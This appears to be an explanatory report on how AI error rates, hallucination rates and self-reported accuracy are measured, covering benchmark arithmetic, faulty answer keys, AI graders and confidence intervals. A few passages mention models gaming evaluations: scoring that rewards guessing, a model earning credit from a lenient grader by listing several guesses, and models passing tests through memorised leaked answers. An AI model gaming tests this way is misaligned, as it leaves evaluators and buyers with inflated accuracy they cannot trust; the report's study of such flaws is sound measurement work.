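# What measured error rates and self-reported accuracy can establish about the reliability of AI outputs

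## What does an error rate count?

AI systems answer questions, summarise documents, write software and sort records, and some of their output is wrong. People who buy, regulate or audit these systems want to know how much, and they usually get a percentage. These percentages come from very different sources. Some researchers run a system on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and count the mistakes. Others check outputs from everyday work. Users report how often a system seems right to them, a model can output a confidence level, and companies publish accuracy figures for the products they sell. Readers hope to learn from all of these how reliable the system is, meaning how dependably it does its intended job under stated operating conditions, with particular users, inputs, tools and settings.

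A model can have several accurate error rates on the same test. In late 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall. It failed to give the right answer to 21% of the questions and gave a wrong answer to about 12%. Of the answers it gave, about 13% were wrong. Its "hallucination rate", as *AA-Omniscience* defines the term, was about 57%. All four figures describe the same run, and they differ only in the numerator or denominator used.

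### Right, wrong and declined

In this invented example, an AI tool reads 1,000 invoices to find the faulty ones, and people then check every invoice by hand.

| | Tool flags it | Tool passes it | Tool declines to judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice is faulty | 80 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| Invoice is sound | 45 | 810 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 825 | 50 | 1,000 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all tasks that the system gets right. The tool correctly flagged 80 faulty invoices and passed 810 sound ones out of 1,000, so its accuracy was 89%. The *error rate* is the share of outputs that are wrong, and it is meaningless without a stated denominator. The tool made 60 wrong calls (15 misses and 45 false alarms), which is 6.0% of all invoices and 6.3% of the 950 it gave a verdict on. An *abstention* is a response in which the system declines to answer or says it does not know, and the tool abstained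 on 5% of invoices. Once a system can abstain, accuracy and error rate no longer add up to 100%, so readers cannot work out one from the other if a seller publishes only one of them.

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a check catches, here 80 of the 100 faulty invoices, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of the other cases that it correctly leaves alone, 810 of 900, or 90%. Both figures count an abstention as a failure. If the analyst excludes the declined invoices, sensitivity rises to 84% and specificity to 95%, even though the tool hasn't changed. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are true cases, in this example 10%. A tool that passed every invoice unread would therefore be 90% accurate, one point better than the tool in the table, but would catch no faulty invoices. The base rate also affects what share of the flags are false alarms, here 45 of 125.

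Sensitivity and specificity suit yes-or-no checks. A question such as "In which year did the court decide this case?" has one right answer and many wrong ones, so testers of question-answering models usually score each response as right, wrong or abstained.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the other three are calculated from them.

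| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 46% | 24% |
| Wrong, as a share of everything not right | 33% | 99% |
| Right minus wrong, in points | −4 | −51 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher on accuracy, but it also made nearly three times as many false statements. Roughly speaking, its readiness to answer almost everything raised its accuracy by two points and its error rate by 49. That looks like a good trade only if an "I don't know" is scored the same as a mistake, and training or choosing models on such a score rewards guessing.

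The choice of formula can reverse the ranking of gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini. Google's later version of the test, SimpleQA Verified, uses the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. On OpenAI's percentages, that formula gives gpt-5-thinking-mini about 30% and o4-mini about 24%. Epoch AI, an independent research group, ran the same test and reports the plain share of right answers in *SimpleQA Verified*. It also tells each model to give its "single best guess", which discourages abstention. Two published scores for the same model on the same test can therefore differ even when both are calculated correctly.

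### The arithmetic of AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, designed the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) to penalize wrong answers. The original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields from law and health to software engineering. An AI agent drafted the questions from authoritative sources, then rewrote or discarded ambiguous ones, and the team kept the set hard by trying questions on models from many laboratories. The models being tested have no access to documents, web search or other tools, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

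A second model then sorts each response into one of four classes. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a kind of coke, and the reference answer, which the test treats as correct, is 24.8. A response of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model is not certain counts as not attempted.

Write *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and not-attempted responses, and *N* for their total. The three main measures are:

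- accuracy = *c* / *N*
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *N*

The middle formula is the unusual one. Jackson and colleagues divide by the responses that were *not correct*, so their hallucination rate measures how often a model says something false, rather than holding back, when it fails to produce the right answer. In ordinary technical use, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, so a reader might take the rate to be the share of answers that contain one. OpenAI uses the same word for wrong answers as a share of all questions. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini has a hallucination rate of 26% by OpenAI's definition and would have 33% by Jackson and colleagues' definition.

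Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions wrongly. The hallucination rate is the share of responses that were wrong among the 100 − 79 = 21% that were not correct, which is 12/21, or about 57%. The model answered rightly or wrongly on 79 + 12 = 91% of the questions, and it was right on 79/91, or about 87%, of those. Both starting figures are whole numbers, and rounding alone would allow a hallucination rate anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Partially correct answers affect only the 87% figure, because it excludes them.

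The 57% does not mean that most of the model's answers are false, because it is not a share of all answers. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when the test was new, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, at 53% to a rival's 39%, yet had a hallucination rate of 88%. If that 88% were a share of all answers, right and wrong answers together would come to more than 140%.

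The opposite mistake is to take a low rate as a sign of knowledge. On version 1.1, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It is not among the top three by net score, and third place scored 64, so its net score is at most 64. With *A* for accuracy and *H* for the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the net score divided by 100 equals *A* − *H*(1 − *A*). Setting this to 0.64 and *H* to 0.04 gives an accuracy of about 65%, which is the highest Gemini 4 Carbon could have at that setting and is well below Fable 5.2's. It is wrong far less often than Fable 5.2, on at most 4% of the questions, because it declines most of the questions it cannot answer.

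Very small models can score well on the same measure by answering hardly any questions. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the older set of 6,000 questions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%. It came from MiniCPM5-1B, which has around a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than leading models. A program that printed "I don't know" every time would have a rate of 0%. Its net score would also be 0, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

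A model's hallucination rate can also rise when the model improves, because the denominator includes only the questions it didn't answer correctly. A model that gets 50 questions out of 100 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40, has a hallucination rate of 10 out of 50, or 20%. If its developer improves it so that it answers 30 of those 40 correctly and nothing else changes, it still gives 10 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50%. This may explain part of Fable 5.2's 57% rate, since the questions it doesn't answer correctly are the hard ones left over from a hard test.

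Two of the 2025 results show that the hallucination rate alone is a poor guide to whether a given answer is right. Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate, while GPT-5 had 39% and 81%. Jackson and colleagues place Haiku among the models with lower knowledge but higher reliability. But about 42% of the answers Haiku gave were right, compared with 44% for GPT-5 (again excluding partial answers), so an answer from either was more likely wrong than right. Haiku did give fewer false answers, about 22 per 100 questions against GPT-5's 49, because it declined to answer more often.

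Whether restraint is worth the lost answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score adds one point for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *q*, answering gains *q* − (1 − *q*) on average, which is positive whenever *q* is above one half. With a penalty of *k* points, the threshold becomes *k* / (1 + *k*). Jackson and colleagues consider a penalty of half a point, which would lower the threshold to one third. A hospital pharmacy might choose a penalty of ten points, and then only answers with at least a 91% chance of being right would be worth giving. With that penalty, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 120 = −41, while a model that never answered would score zero. A model with a 4% hallucination rate that got only half the questions right would get 2% wrong and score 50 − 20 = 30. Readers therefore need to decide on *k* before they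 can use such a list to pick the most reliable model.

An error rate also depends on which questions are asked. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for version 1.1, half the original number. The firm had removed questions that were too easy to tell current models apart, and most models scored lower afterwards although the models had not changed. Rates vary even more between different tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents AA-Omniscience alongside a leaderboard that measures how often models add false information when they summarise news articles. Hallucination rates ran from 1.8% to 5.4% among the top 15 models on the summarising test, and from 22% to 94% across 26 models on AA-Omniscience. These rates are not directly comparable, because a model that summarises is given the facts and the two rates have different denominators.

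### What a reliability claim needs besides a rate

Suppose a law firm wants to claim that a model is reliable for legal research. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply to AI systems the methods engineers use to establish how dependably machines work. They hold that such a claim needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. A percentage, such as an error rate, can be at most part of that evidence.

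In AA-Omniscience, a failure is an answer that contradicts the reference answer or differs from it in meaning. Pan and colleagues want a much broader definition for systems in use, one that includes unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools. They also count a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure. This makes more sense for someone who will rely on the next thousand answers, because a correct answer reached by luck gives no grounds for expecting another, though it may seem harsh to a user who needs one date and gets it. They consider a system reliable when it detects that it lacks support for an answer and abstains or passes the case to a person. That seems right for safety, but a tool that declines half of all urgent queries is of little use, so a sensible definition of failure would also limit how often a system can decline.

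Operating conditions matter because a system can fail even when no single part of it has failed. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. A test of the model's recall would not detect this failure. Settings within one product also matter. At a lower effort setting, Fable 5.2's accuracy on AA-Omniscience is 77% instead of 79%, and its net score is 64 instead of 67.

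The evidence has to match the exact configuration in use, and it no longer applies once the model, the instructions or the document collection changes in a way that matters. Failure counts also need a denominator, such as the number of miles driven. Pan and colleagues reanalyse reports from driverless-car tests on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019, in which companies recorded each time a car left autonomous mode. Waymo reported 224 such events, almost four times as many as Zoox's 58. But per thousand miles, Waymo had 0.083 events and Zoox had 0.593, about seven times as many. Lists of AI failures in the news also lack a denominator. Stanford HAI cites a public database with 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, but we can't tell whether the systems became more or less prone to fail without knowing how much AI use grew over that year.

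The result for Fable 5.2 supports a fairly narrow statement. The model gave a wrong answer about 12% of the time in one pass over 3,000 short factual questions, at its highest effort setting, without tools and with an invitation to abstain. A second pass would give a slightly different rate. To find out how often the model fails on its own kind of work, the law firm would have to define what counts as a failure and test the model on that work.

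### Measured and self-reported figures

An error rate is measured when someone has compared a system's outputs with reference answers and counted the disagreements in a way that others could repeat. Self-reported accuracy comes from an involved party, and it is important to know which one.

Users who say a chatbot is right "most of the time" are giving an impression, rarely based on a list of checked answers. Each error they miss makes the chatbot seem more accurate to them.

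A model's statement that it is 90% sure is itself an output and can be wrong. It becomes informative once someone has tested the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. If a model gives 90% confidence on a thousand questions and gets 600 right, its stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy.

Figures from companies are harder to classify as measurements or self-reports, because a company may well have counted carefully. OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison is both, because the company tested its own models and decided which of them to show and in which table. Outsiders can check such a figure if the company used a public test and disclosed its settings. For factual accuracy, they often have no public test result to check. Stanford HAI looked at which shared benchmarks the developers of seven prominent models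 reported. Almost all published results on common capability tests, such as mathematics and coding, but most entries were empty on a list of safety and responsibility tests that included SimpleQA.

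## Who decides that an answer is wrong?

To measure an error rate, testers choose questions, fix a reference answer for each, collect the system's outputs and grade them. A mistake at any of these steps changes the final figure, and readers can't tell it from a mistake by the system. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide in January 2026, it said in the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for this work were only beginning to emerge.

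*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI checked SimpleQA, the short factual questions on which it compared its two models. Two hired trainers had to agree on every reference answer and support it with pages from at least two websites. Automatic filters looked for questions that left out a unit, had several answers or had an answer that would change over time. Even so, 119 of the 4,326 questions ask for the founding date of a Colombian municipality, according to *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which presents Google's cleaned-up version of the test. A trainer had probably found a quick way to produce questions. A model that doesn't know these dates could lose almost three percentage points.

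Test makers also choose hard questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a similar test whose makers picked questions that a group of freely available models had trouble answering. Error rates on such tests will usually be higher than on the questions people ask every day.

How testers collect the outputs can matter more than which questions they choose. Haas and colleagues tested 13 models on SimpleQA Verified, and the most accurate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 55% of the questions right from memory. The researchers report nearly perfect scores when models can use tools such as web search.

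### Four ways to grade an answer

The simplest grader is a program that checks whether the output is identical to the reference answer. It takes almost no resources to run, gives the same result every time, and works well where an answer can take only one form, as in a mathematics contest whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. Where a correct answer can be written in several ways, it marks any that differ from the reference as wrong. It also marks lucky guesses as correct.

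SimpleQA's grader is an AI model that compares each response with the reference answer and judges whether it is right. It can accept a right answer worded differently from the reference, and it is cheap enough to grade thousands of responses. To find where it was unreliable, Haas and colleagues had it grade each response ten times with the randomness turned up, then read the responses whose grades varied most. The grader was inconsistent when a response added other facts to the right answer, gave an approximate number, or contained hedging or a claim that the information didn't exist. A model could also get credit from a lenient grader by listing several guesses, so the revised instructions count such a list as an abstention unless the model commits to one of them.

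SimpleQA's original grading instructions required numerical answers to match to the last significant figure, so a model that put the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 at 8,333 instead of 8,282 was wrong. Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with a range of acceptable answers for most such questions: about 1% either way for medium-sized quantities, about 5% for very large ones, and no leeway for small counts. On the same 1,073 questions, the change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4. The new rule seems right for a test of general knowledge, but an auditor reconciling two ledgers would want an exact match.

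Human experts can assess reasoning that no answer key covers, but they are slow and often disagree. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), Seo, Han and colleagues had pairs of reviewers from their own team re-examine 344 disputed items from fact-checking tests, at about four minutes per item. The pairs initially agreed on only 52.4% of them. These items were the contentious fifth of a larger set, on which agreement would presumably have been much higher, but testers need experts most for contentious items.

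For software, testers can run the code and see whether it works. SWE-bench Verified, until recently a standard test of programming ability, takes real problems from open-source projects and runs small test programs on each proposed fix. This method doesn't depend on wording, but the test programs may not fit the task. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes some tests that accept only one particular way of writing the fix and others that check for things the task never mentioned. In the original SWE-bench, some tests also failed only because of how the computer was set up.

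Code that passes every test can still be poor. FrontierCode, a newer benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, therefore grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would accept it. In Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark, three AI judges grade each document against a list of criteria, and a document that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

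### Errors in the answer key

In one problem from SVAMP, a school arithmetic benchmark, Jake brings six balloons to a park and buys three more there. The question is how many he brought, and the reference answer is nine instead of six. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports label errors in fifteen benchmarks. Some are wrong answers like this one, and others are questions that make no sense, such as one in which a grasshopper jumps two inches farther than itself.

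The labels used to score AI systems can themselves be wrong, a problem older than chatbots. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged items whose labels looked improbable, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where they reviewed a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for doodles. In ImageNet, for years the standard test of image recognition, 2,916 of 50,000 labels were wrong, or nearly 6%.

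Correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of the models. But on the mislabelled images, larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and scored lower than the smaller ones once people had corrected the labels. A system's measured accuracy can therefore include wrong answers that match errors in the answer key.

For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The AI judge marked 56 of these answers wrong, but inspection showed that 15 of them were right. About 28 others revealed real faults in the question or the reference answer, and the rest were presumably the trainer's own mistakes. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of items were faulty, assuming the judge had never accepted a wrong answer.

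Because the sample was random, that 3% is an estimate for the whole test. Most later auditors looked where they expected to find faults, and their figures are much higher. Haas and colleagues narrowed SimpleQA down to 1,218 questions, then dropped 145 of them, about 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. In narrowing the set, they had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. Good models fail together on questions with wrong reference answers, so the narrowed set would have contained a larger share of these, and the 12% can't be used as an estimate for all of SimpleQA.

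The same caution applies to a 2026 audit by OpenAI, which reviewed the 138 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject working solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark even if the other 362 problems are sound. Three experts had reviewed every problem before the benchmark was released. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so faulty tests may account for much of the apparent room for improvement.

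Fact-checking benchmarks, which test whether a model can tell if a document supports a statement, also contain labelling errors. Seo and colleagues took examples from 14 of them and discarded over 40%, mostly because the statement was too vague to check. Of the 1,749 that remained, 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. After the team corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items, a small specialised fact-checking model fell from second place to fifth. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, found wrong labels on 6% to 21% of the items they sampled from four similar datasets. In the worst dataset, a group of models disagreed with 34.4% of the original labels. Experts sided with the models on 21.2% of all items, so the models' error rate was about 13% instead of 34%.

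In both audits, though, people rechecked only items where some model's answer differed from the label, so they missed any item where the models' answers all matched a wrong label. Corrections made this way can only raise the scores of the models used to flag items. The true share of bad labels is probably higher than either team reports, and the models' true error rates may be higher than the corrected ones.

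Wrong reference answers limit how small an error rate a test can measure reliably. Suppose 3 questions in 100 have a wrong reference answer. A system that answered all 100 correctly would show an error rate of 3%. If a system shows 2%, then at best both answers marked wrong were correct answers to questions with wrong references, and the system made one real error by matching the third wrong reference. At worst, both were real errors on questions with correct references, and the system also matched all three wrong references, for a total of five errors. The measured 2% is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 1% to 5%, and adding more questions of the same quality won't narrow that range.

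A difference of three percentage points hardly mattered when the best models missed half the questions, but it matters a great deal to a buyer who needs to know whether a tool errs on 2% of cases or 4%. Rechecking every answer marked wrong finds only the correct answers that were misgraded. To find wrong answers that were marked right, someone also has to recheck a sample of the answers marked right. Test makers have started to reissue benchmarks with repairs. Terminal-Bench 4.1, for example, has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but updated grading programs, so a score means little without the benchmark's version number.

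### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Even with a flawless answer key, an AI judge makes mistakes of its own. If testers know how often, they can correct for them. Here the judge's sensitivity *s* is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its specificity *t* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Let *A* be the system's true accuracy and *O* the observed accuracy, meaning the share of answers that the judge accepts. The judge accepts a share *s* of the right answers and, by mistake, a share 1 − *t* of the wrong ones:

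*O* = *sA* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *A*) = (1 − *t*) + (*s* + *t* − 1)*A*

Solving for *A* gives the correction:

*A* = (*O* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. Take a judge with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 90% that accepts 91% of a system's answers. The true accuracy is (0.91 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.81 / 0.87, or about 93%. The error rate falls from 9% to about 7%. For 1,000 answers, the counts are roughly these:

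| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 903 | 28 | 931 |
| Answer is wrong | 7 | 62 | 69 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

Nearly a third of the 90 apparent errors are correct answers that the judge marked wrong. The system gives few wrong answers that the judge could accept, so most of the judge's mistakes lower the system's score. A weak system would gain from the judge's mistakes. If only 40% of its answers are right, this judge will accept about 45%. The two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true accuracy of (1 − *t*) / (2 − *s* − *t*), which is about 77% here. The judge therefore overstates the accuracy of systems below that level and understates it for systems above, which narrows the measured gap between them.

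In practice nobody knows *s* and *t* exactly. Testers estimate them by having people grade a sample of answers that the judge has also graded, and the sampling error in those estimates carries over into the corrected figure. Lee and colleagues give its variance as approximately

[*O*(1 − *O*)/*n* + (1 − *A*)² *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₀ + *A*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *t* − 1)²

where *n* is the number of answers in the test, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the human-graded sample. Suppose that *n* is 1,000 and that people graded 100 answers of each kind. The 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions, is then about 93% ± 4 points. The error rate could be anything from about 3% to 11%, which includes the uncorrected 9%. Without the correction, the interval would be only ± 1.8 points, but around the wrong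 number.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the 100 right answers behind the 97%. Even an unlimited number of test questions would only reduce the margin to about 3.6 points. Lee and colleagues suggest having people grade a small sample first, then concentrating the remaining human checks on whichever kind of answer contributes most to the uncertainty. Dividing the same 200 checks into 180 right answers and 20 wrong ones would reduce the margin to about 3.5 points.

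The formula requires both the judge's sensitivity and its specificity, but testers often have only one of them. In the SimpleQA check, the judge accepted 944 answers and wrongly rejected 15, so its sensitivity is about 98% if all 944 deserved acceptance. Its specificity is unknown because someone would have to check the accepted answers for wrong ones. Lee and colleagues note that evaluations with AI judges typically report the raw score without an interval.

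The correction also assumes that the judge is equally good at grading every system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and two AI judges. The correction divides by *s* + *t* − 1, which statisticians call Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, with a confidence interval that included zero. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about eleven.

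A judge's sensitivity and specificity, measured on one model's answers, may not apply to another's. Reusing them saves on human grading, which is the expensive part, but when Fiedler did this, one comparison came out confidently in favour of the less accurate model. In a simulation where the judge's quality differed greatly between the two models, the correction left the comparison further from the truth than the raw scores had. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model and publishing the difference. This reduces the saving from using an AI judge, but it seems unavoidable when two systems are close. Some other methods use human checks of each model's own answers and are more reliable with a poor judge.

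### Leaked questions

A model can also get a question right because it saw the answer in training. Developers train language models to reproduce huge collections of text, much of it from the web, where people post benchmarks together with their answers. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions in a test and would get 10% of fresh questions wrong. Its measured error rate will be 8%, which is lower than the 10% its users will encounter on fresh questions.

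For tests of factual recall, the facts themselves are supposed to be in the training data. The makers of the FACTS test confirmed that each answer appears in Wikipedia. But if a model has learned the test's own pairs of questions and answers, its score no longer indicates how many other facts it can recall. In programming, a model that has memorised the official fix may pass a faulty test that rejects other correct fixes. OpenAI's other stated reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified is that models had been trained on leaked solutions.

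Some test makers keep adding new questions, as LiveCodeBench does with problems from programming competitions. Others keep some questions private and compare scores on the public and private sets. The FACTS test of recall has 1,052 questions in each. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026, it compared the net scores of 86 models on public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and scores on the public questions were on average 0.2 points lower. Widespread leaks would have made them higher. This is good evidence against a general problem, though an average over 86 models could hide a model that had trained on the public questions. The firm had also just removed some easy questions, which may have included leaked ones.

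Private test questions don't stay entirely private when a model runs on its developer's computers, because the questions have to be sent there. Contracts and promises not to keep records offer some protection. A sequestered test avoids the problem by running the model where the questions are kept. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a programme of such tests, which began in July. Outside organisations supply unpublished datasets, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes each score with a measure of its uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model. According to its page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the tests cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme therefore can't yet settle arguments about chatbots' factual errors.

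Many developers won't hand over a valuable model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tried to address this in August 2026 by having Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly old model, tested inside a sealed computing environment. Cryptographic checks are meant to guarantee that Google can't see the questions and the evaluators can't see the model's parameters. The environment is a Google Cloud product, so outsiders have to trust those checks. The unreleased questions came from Singapore's AI safety institute and the industry consortium MLCommons, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

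Secrecy makes faulty answer keys harder to find. Northcutt and colleagues could find thousands of wrong labels because the datasets were public, and Haas and colleagues could repair SimpleQA because OpenAI had published it. When a test is secret, outsiders depend on the organisers to check the answers. Only half of the FACTS test is secret, so anyone can check the other 1,052 questions. If both halves went through the same process, the faults in the public half are a fair guide to those in the secret half.

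## How precise and repeatable is a measured error rate?

Even with a perfect answer key and grader, a measured error rate depends partly on chance. The test makers could have chosen other questions of the same kind, and most AI models give somewhat different output each time they run, so a second test would produce a slightly different error rate. Statisticians can estimate from the first test how large the difference is likely to be.

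Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *p* be the chance that the system gets a randomly chosen question right. The score on one question has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If the questions are independent, the average over *n* questions has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of this is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

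standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

When *n* is large, the measured accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value in 95% of tests. The 95% confidence interval is therefore the measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The same formula works for an error rate, with *p* as the chance of a wrong answer.

A system that answers 91% of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions correctly has a standard error of 0.44 points, which gives a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way. For a score of 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the margin is about 4 points. If neither system abstains, these scores imply error rates of roughly 8% to 10% on SimpleQA and 6% to 14% on GPQA-Diamond. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. On the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.1, a score of 80% would have a margin of nearly 10 points.

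The difference between two models' scores carries the uncertainty of both. Suppose model A gets 90 of 1,000 questions wrong and model B gets 110 wrong. If they took separate tests, the difference of 2 percentage points would have a margin of error of 2.6 points, so it could easily be chance. When both models answer the same questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing them question by question. If both missed the same 70 questions, then A alone missed 20 and B alone missed 40. The shared failures cancel out, the margin falls to about 1.5 points, and A is probably the better model. Buyers can do this calculation only if the testers publish results for each question.

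### Related questions and small tests

The formula for the standard error treats every question as a separate piece of evidence. In the reading test DROP, however, 9,622 questions refer to only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several answers wrong at once. To allow for this, Miller adds a term for each pair of questions in the same group:

(clustered standard error)² = (standard error)² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

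Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two different questions from one group, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If a model tends to get all or none of a group's questions right, most of the products are positive and the interval widens. If the scores within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

Miller found that correcting for related questions raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score on DROP, a reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. By that measure, DROP's 9,622 questions contain about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The standard error nearly doubled on a test that puts the same 250 mathematics problems into ten languages, but rose by only a tenth on another reading test. Even a small group of related questions can matter. If a model that scored 91% on SimpleQA knew either all or none of the test's 119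 Colombian founding dates, that group alone would double the score's margin of error from 0.9 to about 1.8 points.

The interval of 1.96 standard errors also relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell-shaped curve. This approximation can be poor when a test has few questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions per test, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The method did worse on smaller tests, and Miller's correction for related questions didn't fix the problem.

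If a system gets 19 of 20 questions right, the usual formula gives an interval from 85% to 105%, even though accuracy can't exceed 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, which here runs from 76% to 99%. A simple Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely gives almost the same range. Both methods take a line or two of code, so there is little reason to use the usual formula on a small test.

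The usual formula is at its worst when a system makes no mistakes. The standard error is then zero, as if 20 right answers out of 20 proved that the system was perfect. A better approach is to ask how high the true error rate *e* could be without making such a clean result very unlikely. The chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

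The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 20 answers with no errors, the exact limit is 14%. After 100 it is about 3%, and after 1,000 about 0.3%. A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*. A seller who reports no errors in 100 trials has ruled out an error rate of 5%, but not one of 2%. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million trials without an error. The limit assumes that the trials are independent and that the grader would have noticed a mistake.

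### The questions asked and the questions like them

A score can describe how well a system does on the questions in the test, or how well it would do on all questions like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*. Someone checking a developer's published score needs benchmark accuracy, but a buyer usually needs generalized accuracy because the buyer's users won't ask the test questions.

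The best estimate is often nearly the same for both, but the uncertainty is different. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed and only the model's output varies from run to run. For generalized accuracy, the testers also have to allow for the questions they might have chosen instead. Write *V*ₛ for the average variance of the score on one question across repeated runs, and *V*_q for the variance between questions in the model's chance of success. With *K* runs on each of *n* questions, the squared standard errors are:

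- benchmark accuracy: *V*ₛ / (*Kn*)
- generalized accuracy: (*V*_q + *V*ₛ/*K*) / *n*

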